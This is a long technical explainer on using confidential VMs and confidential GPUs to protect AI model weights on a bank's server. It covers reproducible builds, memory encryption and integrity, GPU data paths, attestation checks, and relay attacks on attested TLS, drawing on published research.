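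A reproducible build turns the same source code into the same file, bit for bit, whoever runs it. One party publishes the image, and the others build it themselves and compare. Every step has to be reproducible, including the final packaging. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) notes that the build process for Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, is generally not reproducible. Building an image again may produce a different one, even though measuring the same finished image always gives the same result.

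Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 TEE applications. Only 27 offered both source code and a reference to compare with. The researchers reproduced seven from public documentation and three more with the developers' help, leaving about 91% of the 115 unreproduced. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used build tools designed for reproducibility succeeded, compared with three of the 57 whose main build tool was unspecified. The sample leans heavily towards Intel's older SGX enclaves and includes only three TDX projects, so it is weak evidence about newer confidential VMs.

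Most of the obstacles that Wilde and colleagues could identify were mundane. Microsoft's CCF framework matched only after its developers revealed the name of the folder they had built it in. The documentation for Gramine, which runs ordinary programs in enclaves, named a different version of Linux from the one its developers had used. Two other products generated a new certificate during every build, so their measurements changed each time. For Secret Network, a blockchain platform, the initial measurement and one run-time register matched on TDX, but the other three registers didn't. Ten of the 12 developers the researchers interviewed said they did not prioritise or consider reproducibility.

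Without reproducible builds, the bank has to take the model owner's word for which source code a measurement stands for. An owner who builds the image on a machine it trusts already knows. *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a 2024 talk at the open-source developer conference FOSDEM, calls remote attestation "worthless" without reproducible builds, which is too strong for such an owner but much closer to the truth for the bank.

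Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer two alternatives. Analysts can use binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, but this takes expertise and may miss a well-hidden change. The parties can instead use an image from a third party or an open-source project that has already published such assurances, provided they can check that the assurances are genuine.

A newer approach runs the build inside a TEE. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the build machine hashes the source code and the build settings, measures the finished program, and has the hardware sign a statement that links all three. The owner can keep the source private, although an auditor the bank trusts still has to read the source that matches the hash. Unlike a reproducible build, this method depends on the hardware's attestation key being trustworthy.

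### Why exact matches break

The simplest policy accepts only one exact value, so any update breaks it. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* gives the example of a fleet with three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels and three initial RAM disks. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations for one hardware model and 360 for five. Some machines also start their components in a slightly different order from one boot to the next, which changes the registers even when the software is identical.

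Confidential VMs are easier to manage because the launch digest leaves out the physical server's firmware and the model owner can control the whole image. But giving the virtual machine more processors still changes the digest, because it covers each processor's initial state. A security patch to the kernel also changes the digest, and if the bank installs the patch before the owner has approved the new digest, the model won't start.

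A verifier can use a more flexible policy by judging the entries in the event log, but then it has to understand every manufacturer's format. It can also accept any set of values that a trusted key has signed, but then whoever holds that key decides what may run. Amazon avoids the problem for part of the boot by making two registers constant. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that these registers would generally measure early boot code that Amazon controls, and that fixed values let it update the code safely, so the customer can't tell from those registers when that code has changed.

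### What starts after launch

The launch digest does not change while the virtual machine runs. If an attacker exploits a bug in the inference server an hour after launch, an attestation report generated a minute later still contains the approved digest. Asad and colleagues note that the digest also omits code the machine downloads after it starts.

Software inside the machine can measure what it loads later. For example, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash kernel extensions before they run. It needs somewhere safe to store the hashes, such as TDX's run-time registers or a virtual TPM. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) reports that on Google's plain SEV machines the hypervisor managed the virtual TPM, so the platform operator could have falsified the record. On SEV-SNP, a virtual TPM can run inside the protected machine, at a higher privilege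 level than its operating system.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, apply the same idea to AI applications. They are concerned about administrators of Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to manage large numbers of applications. Such an administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential VM with full privileges, and the launch digest doesn't change. EnclaveX therefore gives the decryption keys to one measured application instead of to the whole virtual machine:

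1. The boot chain measures the kernel inside the virtual machine, including a special module that EnclaveX adds.
2. The module has the GPU driver collect evidence from the GPU.
3. An attestation service, which runs in a TEE of its own, checks the evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU and then issues the module a signing key.
4. The module hashes the AI application and signs the hash.
5. The service compares the hash with the user's policy and, if it matches, sends the application its decryption keys.

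EnclaveX protects the application's memory from the rest of the virtual machine by disabling the kernel's functions for copying a program's memory, without adding any encryption. A Linux administrator with full privileges usually has other ways to reach that memory, such as loading their own kernel module, so the measured kernel has to block those as well. The hash also covers only the application's code, so an attacker who takes over the application through a bug can use its keys without changing the hash.

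Schambach and colleagues ran EnclaveX on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H200 GPU. Attesting the virtual machine and the GPU took 1.161 seconds on average, and attesting the application added 0.015 seconds, or about 1.3%. The test application did nothing except exit, so the result doesn't show how long it takes to measure a full inference server. Individual timings varied by about ten times the 0.015-second average increase. An eight-billion-parameter model ran no measurably slower with EnclaveX than in an ordinary confidential VM. However, the ordinary confidential VM had a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% compared with an unprotected machine, much more than the 7% that Allen and colleagues cite.

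The timing tests also left out parts of the security check. The server was a pre-production model whose signatures led to a different Intel root key, so the researchers didn't verify its quote. They also ignored GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognise. They installed the module's signing key by hand, although in the design the module receives that key only after the virtual machine passes attestation.

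## Protecting memory on the CPU and the GPU

The approved software has started on the bank's server, and the decrypted weights are now in memory. The hypervisor still manages that memory and can remap or reclaim it, so the hardware has to keep the weights private from the hypervisor.

### Memory encryption

Gu and colleagues explain that the processor's memory controller encrypts each confidential VM's private memory under a separate temporary key. The processor never gives this key to the hypervisor, so an administrator who copies the VM's memory, or a thief who removes a memory chip, gets only ciphertext. The VM needs some memory outside this encryption to exchange data with disks, networks and GPUs, and it can mark that memory as shared.

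Server processors typically encrypt memory with AES in a mode called XTS, or a close relative of it. AES works on 16 bytes at a time, and XTS mixes in a value T that depends on the address:

C = AES(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. Because T differs from one address to the next, two identical blocks of weights look unrelated in memory. But the encryption is deterministic, so under one key the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program switches a setting between 0 and 1 and nothing else in the block changes, an observer sees two ciphertexts alternate and can follow the setting without the key. Weights reveal little this way because the program writes them once and then only reads them, whereas cryptographic keys and the intermediate results of a prompt change far more often.

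XTS also can't detect tampering. If someone alters a block of ciphertext, the processor decrypts it to 16 bytes of nonsense and carries on.

### Who owns each page

Encryption alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from overwriting a confidential VM's memory or swapping one piece of it for another. AMD's early confidential VMs had this weakness. The NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) therefore recommends AMD processors with SEV-SNP, which adds protection against attacks on memory integrity.

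SEV-SNP keeps a reverse map table with an entry for each page of physical memory, usually 4 KB. The entry records which VM owns the page, at which address that VM should see it, and whether the VM has accepted it. The hypervisor can request changes through a special instruction but can't write to the table directly. The following example shows how the table prevents a swap:

1. The hypervisor assigns physical page 700 to the confidential VM as its page 20. The processor records this and marks the page as not yet accepted.
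2. The VM accepts page 20.
3. Whenever the VM uses page 20, the processor checks that the VM owns physical page 700 and that the table lists it as page 20.
4. The hypervisor puts physical page 900 in its place. The VM hasn't accepted this page, so its next access causes an error instead of returning the wrong data.

The VM's operating system has to keep a record of which pages it has accepted. If it accepted the same page number twice, the hypervisor could switch that number between two valid pages.

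The processor also blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that a confidential VM owns. On many SEV-SNP machines, the hypervisor can still read the page's ciphertext and look for the repetitions described above without physical access to the hardware. AMD's newer processors can return a fixed value instead of the ciphertext.

Intel's TDX gives more of this work to software. The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can enter only through defined calls. The hypervisor calls the module to create a VM, add a page to it or run it. The module keeps its own record of page ownership and controls the tables that translate the VM's private addresses into physical ones. It also saves and clears the processor's registers before returning control to the hypervisor, because they may contain plaintext. Intel publishes the module's source code and can fix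 bugs in it with an update, but a bug can undermine every confidential VM on the machine.

### Memory freshness

Memory freshness is the guarantee that reading an address returns the latest value written to it. It differs from the freshness of attestation evidence, which a nonce provides.

Suppose the software in the VM replaces the value "access allowed" with "access revoked". Someone with a device attached to the memory chips could record the old ciphertext before the change and put it back afterward. The old ciphertext decrypts correctly because the address and the key are the same. The ownership checks also pass, because the page still belongs to the same VM at the same address. TDX can store a short checksum with each piece of memory, but the attacker can restore the old checksum along with the old data.

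Intel's original SGX prevented this with an integrity tree. The processor kept a counter for each 64-byte line of memory, increased it at every write, and included it in the line's checksum. The chip could not hold all the counters, so further counters protected them, and so on up to a root that stayed inside the processor.

The tree worked for the small protected areas of early SGX machines, typically 128 MB. If one line holds eight counters, a 128 MB area contains 2²¹ = 8⁷ lines and needs seven levels of counters, while a server with 1 TB of memory has 2³⁴ lines and needs 12 levels. A read may have to check every level that isn't already in the processor's cache, and a write has to update them. The counters alone would take up 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7 as much space as the data, or more than 140 GB for 1 TB.

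An eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter already needs 16 GB of memory. Intel dropped the integrity tree when it brought SGX to its larger servers in 2021, which allowed up to 512 GB of protected memory per processor. SEV-SNP and TDX don't have one either. Omitting the tree is a large part of the trade-off between physical resistance and capacity that Allen and colleagues describe.

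TDX stops a hypervisor from replaying old memory, but it doesn't stop someone with equipment on the memory bus, such as a bank employee with access to the server room. Descriptions of TDX can obscure this limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), for example, lists replay among the kinds of tampering that the hardware detects.

### An ordinary GPU beside a protected CPU

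Confidential VMs existed before confidential GPUs, and a model owner could connect an ordinary GPU to one. This approach works for disks and network cards because they only store or transmit data. The VM encrypts the data in its private memory and sends the device the ciphertext, so the device never needs the key.

A GPU has to compute with the weights, so an ordinary GPU must receive them in plaintext. The weights cross PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards, and then sit in GPU memory. According to Gu and colleagues, a host administrator can read and change the memory and control registers of a GPU in normal mode. They also cite earlier work that reconstructed neural networks by recording traffic on the memory and PCIe connections. The bank's administrators could copy the model from the GPU, so they would have no reason to attack the protected CPU.

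A protected CPU can hide the prompt from an ordinary GPU. For a layer with weights W and input x, it chooses a random mask r, sends x + r to the GPU and receives

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr

It then subtracts Wr, which it computed beforehand. The GPU never receives x unmasked, but it still needs W, so masking protects the data owner's input and leaves the model owner's weights exposed.

Researchers also tried to protect the GPU. Graviton (2018) changed the part of the GPU that processes commands, but it could be tested only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was closed. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection to the GPU, but it didn't protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. SAGE (2023) avoided new hardware by using an SGX enclave to check the GPU's software. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, were the first commercial GPUs with a confidential mode.

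### A block of weights on its way into the GPU

A confidential GPU still depends on a confidential VM, which prepares the data and controls the GPU. For one block of weights, the process has six steps:

1. *The GPU starts in confidential mode.* The host switches the mode on, and it takes effect at the next reset. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. A firewall then blocks the host from most control registers and from the protected region, which makes up most of the GPU's memory.
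2. *The VM and the GPU agree on keys.* The NVIDIA driver inside the VM and the firmware in the GPU carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value and both compute the same secret. Someone who records the exchange can't compute it. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from the secret for different engines, directions and privilege levels.
3. *The GPU proves its identity.* The VM obtains the GPU's certificates and a signed report of its firmware. The driver accepts no work until the VM sets a "ready" flag.
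4. *The VM encrypts the block.* The plaintext block is in the VM's private memory, which the GPU can't access. The driver's software encrypts it with a session key and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read.
5. *The GPU fetches and decrypts the block.* A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, brings the ciphertext across PCIe, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region.
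6. *The GPU computes.* Its processing units work on the plaintext weights at full speed. Once they have used the protected region, the hardware stops them from accessing unprotected memory. Results leave the GPU encrypted under another key.

Before the GPU becomes available to anyone else, it erases its memory and deletes the session keys.

NVIDIA uses AES-GCM on the link. This mode attaches a tag that reveals any change to the ciphertext and mixes a number called an initialization vector into each message. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that both sides count messages and that the receiver uses its own count to check each one. If an attacker resends an old message, the check fails because the receiver's count has advanced. The link therefore has the replay protection that server memory lacks. This protection adds very little overhead because messages arrive in order and each side needs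 only one counter per channel, whereas a processor reads memory in any order and would need a counter for every line.

NVIDIA (2025) warned in its August release notes that transfers would fail if the counters ran out, and advised customers to change keys often. The same release couldn't change keys during operation on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, or in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. Customers using the multi-GPU mode had to restart the VM.

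The weights in the GPU's main memory are not encrypted. The firewall keeps the host out, and in data-centre GPUs such as the H100 the memory chips are in the same package as the processor. Opening the package to reach the connections between them would be difficult and could destroy the chip, and NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, has memory chips outside the package, and NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between them and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid describe weights in GPU memory generally as encrypted, which doesn't match Gu and colleagues' account of the H100.

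Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters and hardware debugging port, since both could reveal what a program is doing. Developers can use a separate mode in which the counters work. According to NVIDIA, the "ready" flag is already set in that mode, but attestation fails. A model owner who relied on the flag and skipped attestation could send weights to a GPU in developer mode.

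### What outside researchers could check

NVIDIA has published overviews and patents but no full specification of the design. Gu and colleagues tested the design on a server with AMD SEV-SNP processors and eight H100s, but they could assign only one H100 to a confidential VM. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and replaced a software library to observe the closed parts indirectly.

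Researchers read, four bytes at a time, the whole 16 MB address range that the host uses to access the H100's control registers. In confidential mode, 99.78% of about 4.2 million reads returned zero, compared with about 12% in normal mode. But 1,042 locations still returned other values. No public document explains what each register does, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these values were harmless.

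They then examined six routes by which data travels between the VM and the GPU, and found several weaknesses:

- The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor, but not the message headers or the positions in the queue. The host can follow this activity, and it could change the order of commands or make some repeat or disappear.
- Large transfers through the control processor take measurably longer than small ones. The researchers logged 4,394 transfers during the life of one VM and concluded that the timing could reveal their size.
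- Some queue data for NVIDIA's shared CPU-GPU memory system is unprotected. An attacker could try to redirect the GPU to other commands, but the GPU should reject commands without a valid signature.
- Commands to erase memory have signatures but no encryption, and the signal that reports completion has neither. A host could therefore tamper with that signal.

These weaknesses mainly reveal when the GPU is working and on what kind of task, and some could disturb its operation. None of them exposed the weights. The researchers reported all of them to NVIDIA.

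However, the researchers couldn't examine the route that carries the weights, because it runs through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. They saw CUDA request the copy engines' session keys, but they describe the rest of their account as reasoned speculation. Steps 4 and 5 above therefore rest on NVIDIA's description and on an inference that fits it. The researchers also couldn't establish the exact order in which the GPU's internal processors start, or why its security processor can decrypt data but not encrypt it, a limitation that leaves the completion signal unprotected.

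### Several GPUs

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a large model needs several GPUs. Often each GPU holds part of every layer, and the GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. The weights normally stay on the same GPU after loading, but the intermediate results depend on both the prompt and the weights. Someone who recorded enough of these results could learn about the prompt and perhaps reconstruct parts of the model.

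| Generation | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU | Largest protected group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Unencrypted | Eight GPUs in one VM |
| Blackwell | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted | Eight GPUs in one VM |
| Rubin, as announced | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs of a server and the four switches between them to one confidential VM. This keeps other tenants out but leaves the NVLink traffic in plaintext. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic and calls the design an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security". The reply adds that an attacker would need a scarce protocol analyser and would probably have to modify the circuit board. These obstacles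 offer some reassurance in a cloud data centre with guards and many customers, but less in a building that the suspected attacker owns.

Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink itself, but NVIDIA announced the feature before customers could use it. The August 2025 edition of the white paper describes eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink in one VM. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, however, limit each VM to one B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported eight B200s working with a newer driver. NVIDIA now lists the feature for the B200 and the newer B300.

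Direct access to the VM's memory has taken longer. The TDISP standard lets a confidential VM admit a device to its trusted area, and the IDE standard encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. Together they would make bounce buffers unnecessary. Gu and colleagues report that the 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux received its first support for IDE in February 2026. The system that Asad and Grunseid tested didn't have direct access either.

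Encrypted NVLink protects data only within a server. When a model spans several servers, data moving between them has to pass through the CPU on both sides, because confidential mode doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly.

The Rubin generation extends the protected area from a server to a rack, which NVIDIA calls the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* promises speeds close to those of an unencrypted system. These are the manufacturer's claims, and neither the H100 security study nor the B200 benchmark covers Rubin. Rubin also changes whom the model owner has to trust, because NVIDIA designs both the CPU and the GPU. A flaw in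 NVIDIA's root key or firmware could therefore affect both.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured how much confidential mode slows a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without confidential mode on the same hardware and disks. They didn't test whether the protection works.

| Workload | Model | Cost of confidential mode |
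| --- | --- | --- |
| One GPU, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 34% to 39% lower throughput |
| One GPU, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% median across request sizes, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, patched | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, patched | MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | MiniMax-M2.7 | 14.4% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 41-billion-parameter model | 13% longer per step with 16-bit numbers, 24% with 8-bit |

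SGLang is a widely used program for serving language models. MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion parameters but uses only about six billion for each token.

On a single GPU, most of the slowdown comes from the CPU submitting work to the GPU. Confidential mode adds about 12.25 microseconds to each submission. In a test with vLLM, another serving program, the CPU made about 185 submissions for each step of text generation, so the predicted increase was about 2.27 milliseconds per step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that otherwise took 4.51 milliseconds. Recording many instructions as one CUDA graph, which the CPU submits all at once, removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

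Standard SGLang also loses time in confidential mode because the GPU has to wait while each finished token is copied back to the CPU. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token during the copy. The patch moves the copying to a separate worker. The table's results before and after the patch don't measure the patch's effect on any one model, because they come from models of very different sizes and a fixed delay affects a small model more.

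With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. It reduces bandwidth by 10% to 18%, depending on the kind of transfer, and makes small writes between GPUs take about four times as long. Reading the prompt causes much more traffic between the GPUs than writing each token does. A longer answer spreads the overhead of reading the prompt over more tokens, so the performance loss falls from 14.4% at 256 tokens to about 1% at 2,048. Most of these figures come from single runs, and two single runs of the same eight-GPU setting gave 4.8% and 1.1%. The repeated measurements of about 3% are more reliable.

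Encryption makes loading weights onto the GPU much slower. In one test, it cut the transfer rate from 51.6 GB per second to 3.5, so 100 GB of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of two. This delay hardly matters for a model that stays on the GPU for days, but it rules out designs that constantly move weights in and out.

NVIDIA ran its own test with Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server. Only two of the 14 settings reached the advertised 98% of normal performance. The losses ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%, which agrees fairly well with the independent results for Blackwell.

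Older figures for Hopper are a poor guide to these systems. EnclaveX reports an overhead of 35% to 63% on an H200, which is similar to or higher than the loss with unpatched software on a B200. Slow submissions and lost overlap may explain much of the H200 overhead, but the paper's tests didn't separate the causes.

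## Checking attestation evidence

The bank's server can now sign evidence about its chip and the software it started. Before the key broker releases a key, someone has to check that evidence. The internet standards body IETF names the parties to this check in RFC 9334, its architecture for Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS). In the bank's case, the roles are:

- The *attester* produces the evidence. Here it is the confidential VM together with its GPUs.
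- *Endorsers* certify the hardware's keys. AMD or Intel does this for the processor, and NVIDIA for the GPUs.
- *Reference value providers* supply the expected measurements. The model owner provides them for the VM's image, and NVIDIA for the GPU's firmware.
- The *verifier* compares the evidence with the endorsements, the reference values and a policy, and issues an attestation result.
- The *relying party* acts on the result. For the weights, this is the key broker. The bank is also a relying party if it wants to check the software before sending customer records to it.

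Whoever writes the verifier's policy has a separate role, the verifier owner, and can determine the result without touching the evidence.

In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain two ways evidence can reach the verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result and shows it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and has the verifier check it. One passport can serve many relying parties, but it may describe a state that has since changed, so the key broker has to limit its age. A background check can use a new nonce for every request. Cocos AI, the authors' platform for joint computation in confidential VMs, uses the background-check model and runs the verifier on the client's own computer.

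### What the reports contain

| Report | Field | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPU | Chip identifier | Which processor signed the report (Intel puts this in the certificate) |
| CPU | Firmware versions | Which security firmware and microcode the processor uses |
| CPU | Launch measurement | The hash of the VM's initial memory |
| CPU | Policy flags | Whether the host may debug the VM or move it to another machine |
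| CPU | Report data | 64 bytes that software in the VM chooses |
| GPU | Nonce | The random number that the requester supplied |
| GPU | Driver and startup firmware versions | Which reference values apply |
| GPU | Firmware measurements | Hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings |
| Both | Signature | The attestation key signed exactly these fields |

AMD's attestation report lists several firmware versions because an operator can install new firmware and still be able to roll it back. The committed version is the lowest one the processor will accept. A verifier that checks only the current version may approve a machine that the operator can roll back to vulnerable firmware.

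AMD's report also gives the privilege level of the software that requested it. This matters when a virtual TPM runs at a higher privilege level than the VM's operating system. A verifier that ignores the level could mistake a report requested by the operating system for one requested by the virtual TPM.

The report data field links the evidence to outside data, such as a nonce or a public key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that AMD's firmware signs these bytes without interpreting them. If the field contains a public key, the signature shows that the VM submitted the key, but not that the VM alone has the matching private key.

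### The checks in order

1. *Certificate chain.* The verifier follows the certificates from the attestation key to the manufacturer's root key, using its own copy of the root. Without this check, it would mistake a program with a home-made key for a genuine processor.
2. *Revocation.* The verifier looks up each certificate in a recent revocation list. Otherwise it would trust a key that the manufacturer already knows an attacker has stolen. It also has to check the list's date, because someone who controls the network can supply an old list with a valid signature.
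3. *Firmware version.* The verifier requires a minimum version and compares the report with the certificate. If it omits this step, it will treat a genuine chip with a published vulnerability as secure.
4. *Debug and security flags.* Debugging has to be off, because it lets the hypervisor decrypt the VM's memory, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains. The launch measurement doesn't cover the debug flag. A verifier that ignores the flag would therefore conclude that an approved image is private when the host can read it.
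5. *Signature.* The verifier checks the signature on the report with the certified key. Certificates are public, so without this check anyone could attach a real chip's certificate to an invented report.
6. *Nonce.* The verifier compares the nonce in the evidence with the one it issued. Otherwise the bank could save a report, modify the server and send the old report, which the verifier would take as a description of the server's current state.
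7. *Measurements.* The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. A genuine chip also signs reports about malicious software, so without this step the verifier would accept any program as the approved one.
8. *Policy decision.* The verifier applies the model owner's remaining rules, such as which chips may run the model and how many GPUs must report. If it skipped them, it would treat a sound machine as an authorised one, even if the machine belonged to someone who never bought the model.

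NVIDIA requires the system to fail closed, so a mismatch in the policy or the supporting certificates also blocks the key.

The verifier reads the firmware version and flags before checking their signature. On AMD machines it can't avoid this, because it needs the chip identifier and version numbers to request the right certificate. It has to treat these values as unconfirmed until the signature check succeeds.

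Short descriptions of attestation often leave out some of these checks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three: a signature that leads back to the manufacturer, a matching measurement and a fresh nonce. A VM running in debug mode on outdated firmware could pass all three.

Published software has had similar gaps. Sardar and colleagues list an August 2026 advisory in which Cocos AI disclosed that its verifier could accept AMD evidence with empty or missing report data, which leaves no nonce to check. In the same month, Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential computing software, disclosed that its generated policies failed to detect some substituted images. Both companies rated these flaws critical. Even a verifier without such bugs will accept a forged report from compromised hardware. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues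 (2026) produced such reports on Intel TDX in *DDRop*.

### Joining the CPU and GPU evidence

Suppose the bank has two servers. Server A runs the approved VM on a genuine processor, but its GPU is in normal mode. Server B has a GPU in confidential mode. The bank passes the verifier's nonce to both servers and returns the CPU report from A with the GPU report from B. Both reports are genuine and contain the right nonce. If the verifier checks them separately and the VM doesn't check its own GPU, the VM on server A receives the key and loads the weights onto a GPU whose memory the bank's administrators can read.

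A shared nonce doesn't prevent this, because the bank can give the same number to any machine. The approved software in the VM has to connect the two reports. It can do so in four steps:

1. The VM sets up its encrypted session with the GPU, which signs its part of the key exchange.
2. The VM requests a GPU report that includes the verifier's nonce, and confirms that the report and the key exchange come from the same certified device.
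3. It computes H(n ‖ K ‖ H(R)), where n is the nonce, K is a public key that the VM generated and R is the GPU report.
4. It puts the result in the report data field and has the CPU sign it.

The verifier repeats the calculation with the GPU report it received. If the bank substitutes the report from server B, the result does not match the CPU's signed value. This method depends on the launch measurement, because malicious software in the VM could include any GPU report. A server with eight GPUs needs a report from each one, since a single GPU in normal mode would expose its share of the weights.

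In the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, a remote party checks an Intel TDX quote together with an NVIDIA report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the check succeeds. Their performance tests didn't cover whether an attacker could combine reports from different machines.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) solves a related problem for two TEEs on one CPU, where one obtains the evidence and the other serves the application that needs it. Both derive the same key from the machine's hardware. The first TEE encrypts the verifier's nonce with this key, and the second has to decrypt it. If an attacker forwards the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. A GPU can't derive the CPU's key, so a confidential GPU still needs the session-based method.

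### Who should run the verifier

Intel's Trust Authority service checks attestation evidence and signs a token with the result. SCRT Labs, which runs confidential VMs, built the service into all of its VMs in May 2026. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026), which announced the change, presents this as separating the host from the party that judges it. But SCRT Labs writes the default policy, so Intel's signature on the default token confirms only that the machine meets the host's own rules. Customers can add their own policies and receive a separate token for each. Intel is also checking its own hardware, so the service isn't an independent check on Intel's decisions about which firmware is safe.

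A cloud provider's verifier is convenient, and the provider knows which machines it owns. But confidential computing is meant to keep the provider out, and an insider who controls the verifier can approve any machine. A verifier run by the bank would give the model owner no protection, because the bank could also approve any machine.

The model owner has the most to lose if the verifier wrongly approves a machine that will receive its weights, and it can compute the VM's reference values itself. To run the verifier, the owner must follow certificates, revocation lists and firmware advisories from at least two manufacturers, and prevent its own staff from loosening the policy. The bank has no reason to accept the owner's judgement on whether the software leaks prompts, so it needs a second verifier for the same VM, with its own policy and nonces.

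A third party could check the evidence for both sides. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026) reports that DigiCert, a company that issues web certificates, will check workloads and machines in Google Cloud. This makes customers less dependent on Google's statements, but DigiCert still relies on the chip makers' keys, and its signing key gives attackers another target. A model owner with valuable weights and the staff to maintain a verifier is better off running its own.

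### Relay and diversion

Evidence that passes every check shows that an approved VM exists, but not that the VM is at the other end of the connection. An attacker can exploit this in two ways.

In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects a connection meant for one server to another that runs the same approved software. The evidence is genuine and comes from the machine that receives the data. The attacker benefits if that machine is less secure, for example because it is in a workshop with equipment attached to its memory.

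In a relay attack, the client's connection ends at the attacker's computer, which needs no TEE, and the attacker obtains the evidence from a genuine server elsewhere. The attacker can read the client's data and still pass requests on to the genuine server, so the service appears to work normally. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

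Attested TLS is meant to prevent these attacks by combining attestation with TLS. A TLS connection starts with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which the client sends gˣ, the server replies with gʸ, and gˣʸ becomes the shared secret. The client sends application data only after the server has sent its certificate and signed the messages exchanged so far.

Many systems send the evidence during this handshake, an approach called intra-handshake attestation. In Cocos AI's original design, the client sends a 64-byte nonce, and the VM generates a new key pair for each connection. The VM puts a hash of the public key and the nonce in its report data and embeds the signed report in its TLS certificate. The client computes the same hash and checks the report.

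### Seven bindings, none of them sufficient

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven choices for the report data using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. None prevented relay to another machine.

| Value in the report data | Where it is used |
| --- | --- |
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's original design |
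| Client's attestation nonce | No product named |
| Early exporter | No product named |
| Server's public key | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

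Every TLS client sends a random number called the TLS nonce. The attestation nonce is an additional random number for the evidence. The early exporter is a value computed from the client's opening message, before the server has contributed anything, so it can't identify the secret that the two sides will share.

If the client checks only the nonce, an attacker can defeat the check without breaking into anything. The attacker copies the client's nonce into a new connection to a genuine server, receives evidence containing it, and passes that evidence back to the client.

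Adding the server's public key to the evidence makes the attack much harder. To use the relayed evidence, the attacker has to sign the handshake with the matching private key, which should exist only inside the VM. In their reply to the findings, Miladinovic and colleagues stress that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, but they concede that the evidence adds no protection once someone has the key.

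An attacker may be able to get the key without breaking the VM's memory protection. Software may generate the key outside the VM and copy it in, or a bug may leak it. Poor random numbers can also make the key predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, where some random-number instructions could report success but return values that weren't random enough. They don't claim that this flaw has exposed a key in any attested TLS product.

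The researchers express a secure binding as a condition:

for all e, x and y: if the client accepts evidence e with key x, and the server produced e with key y, then x = y

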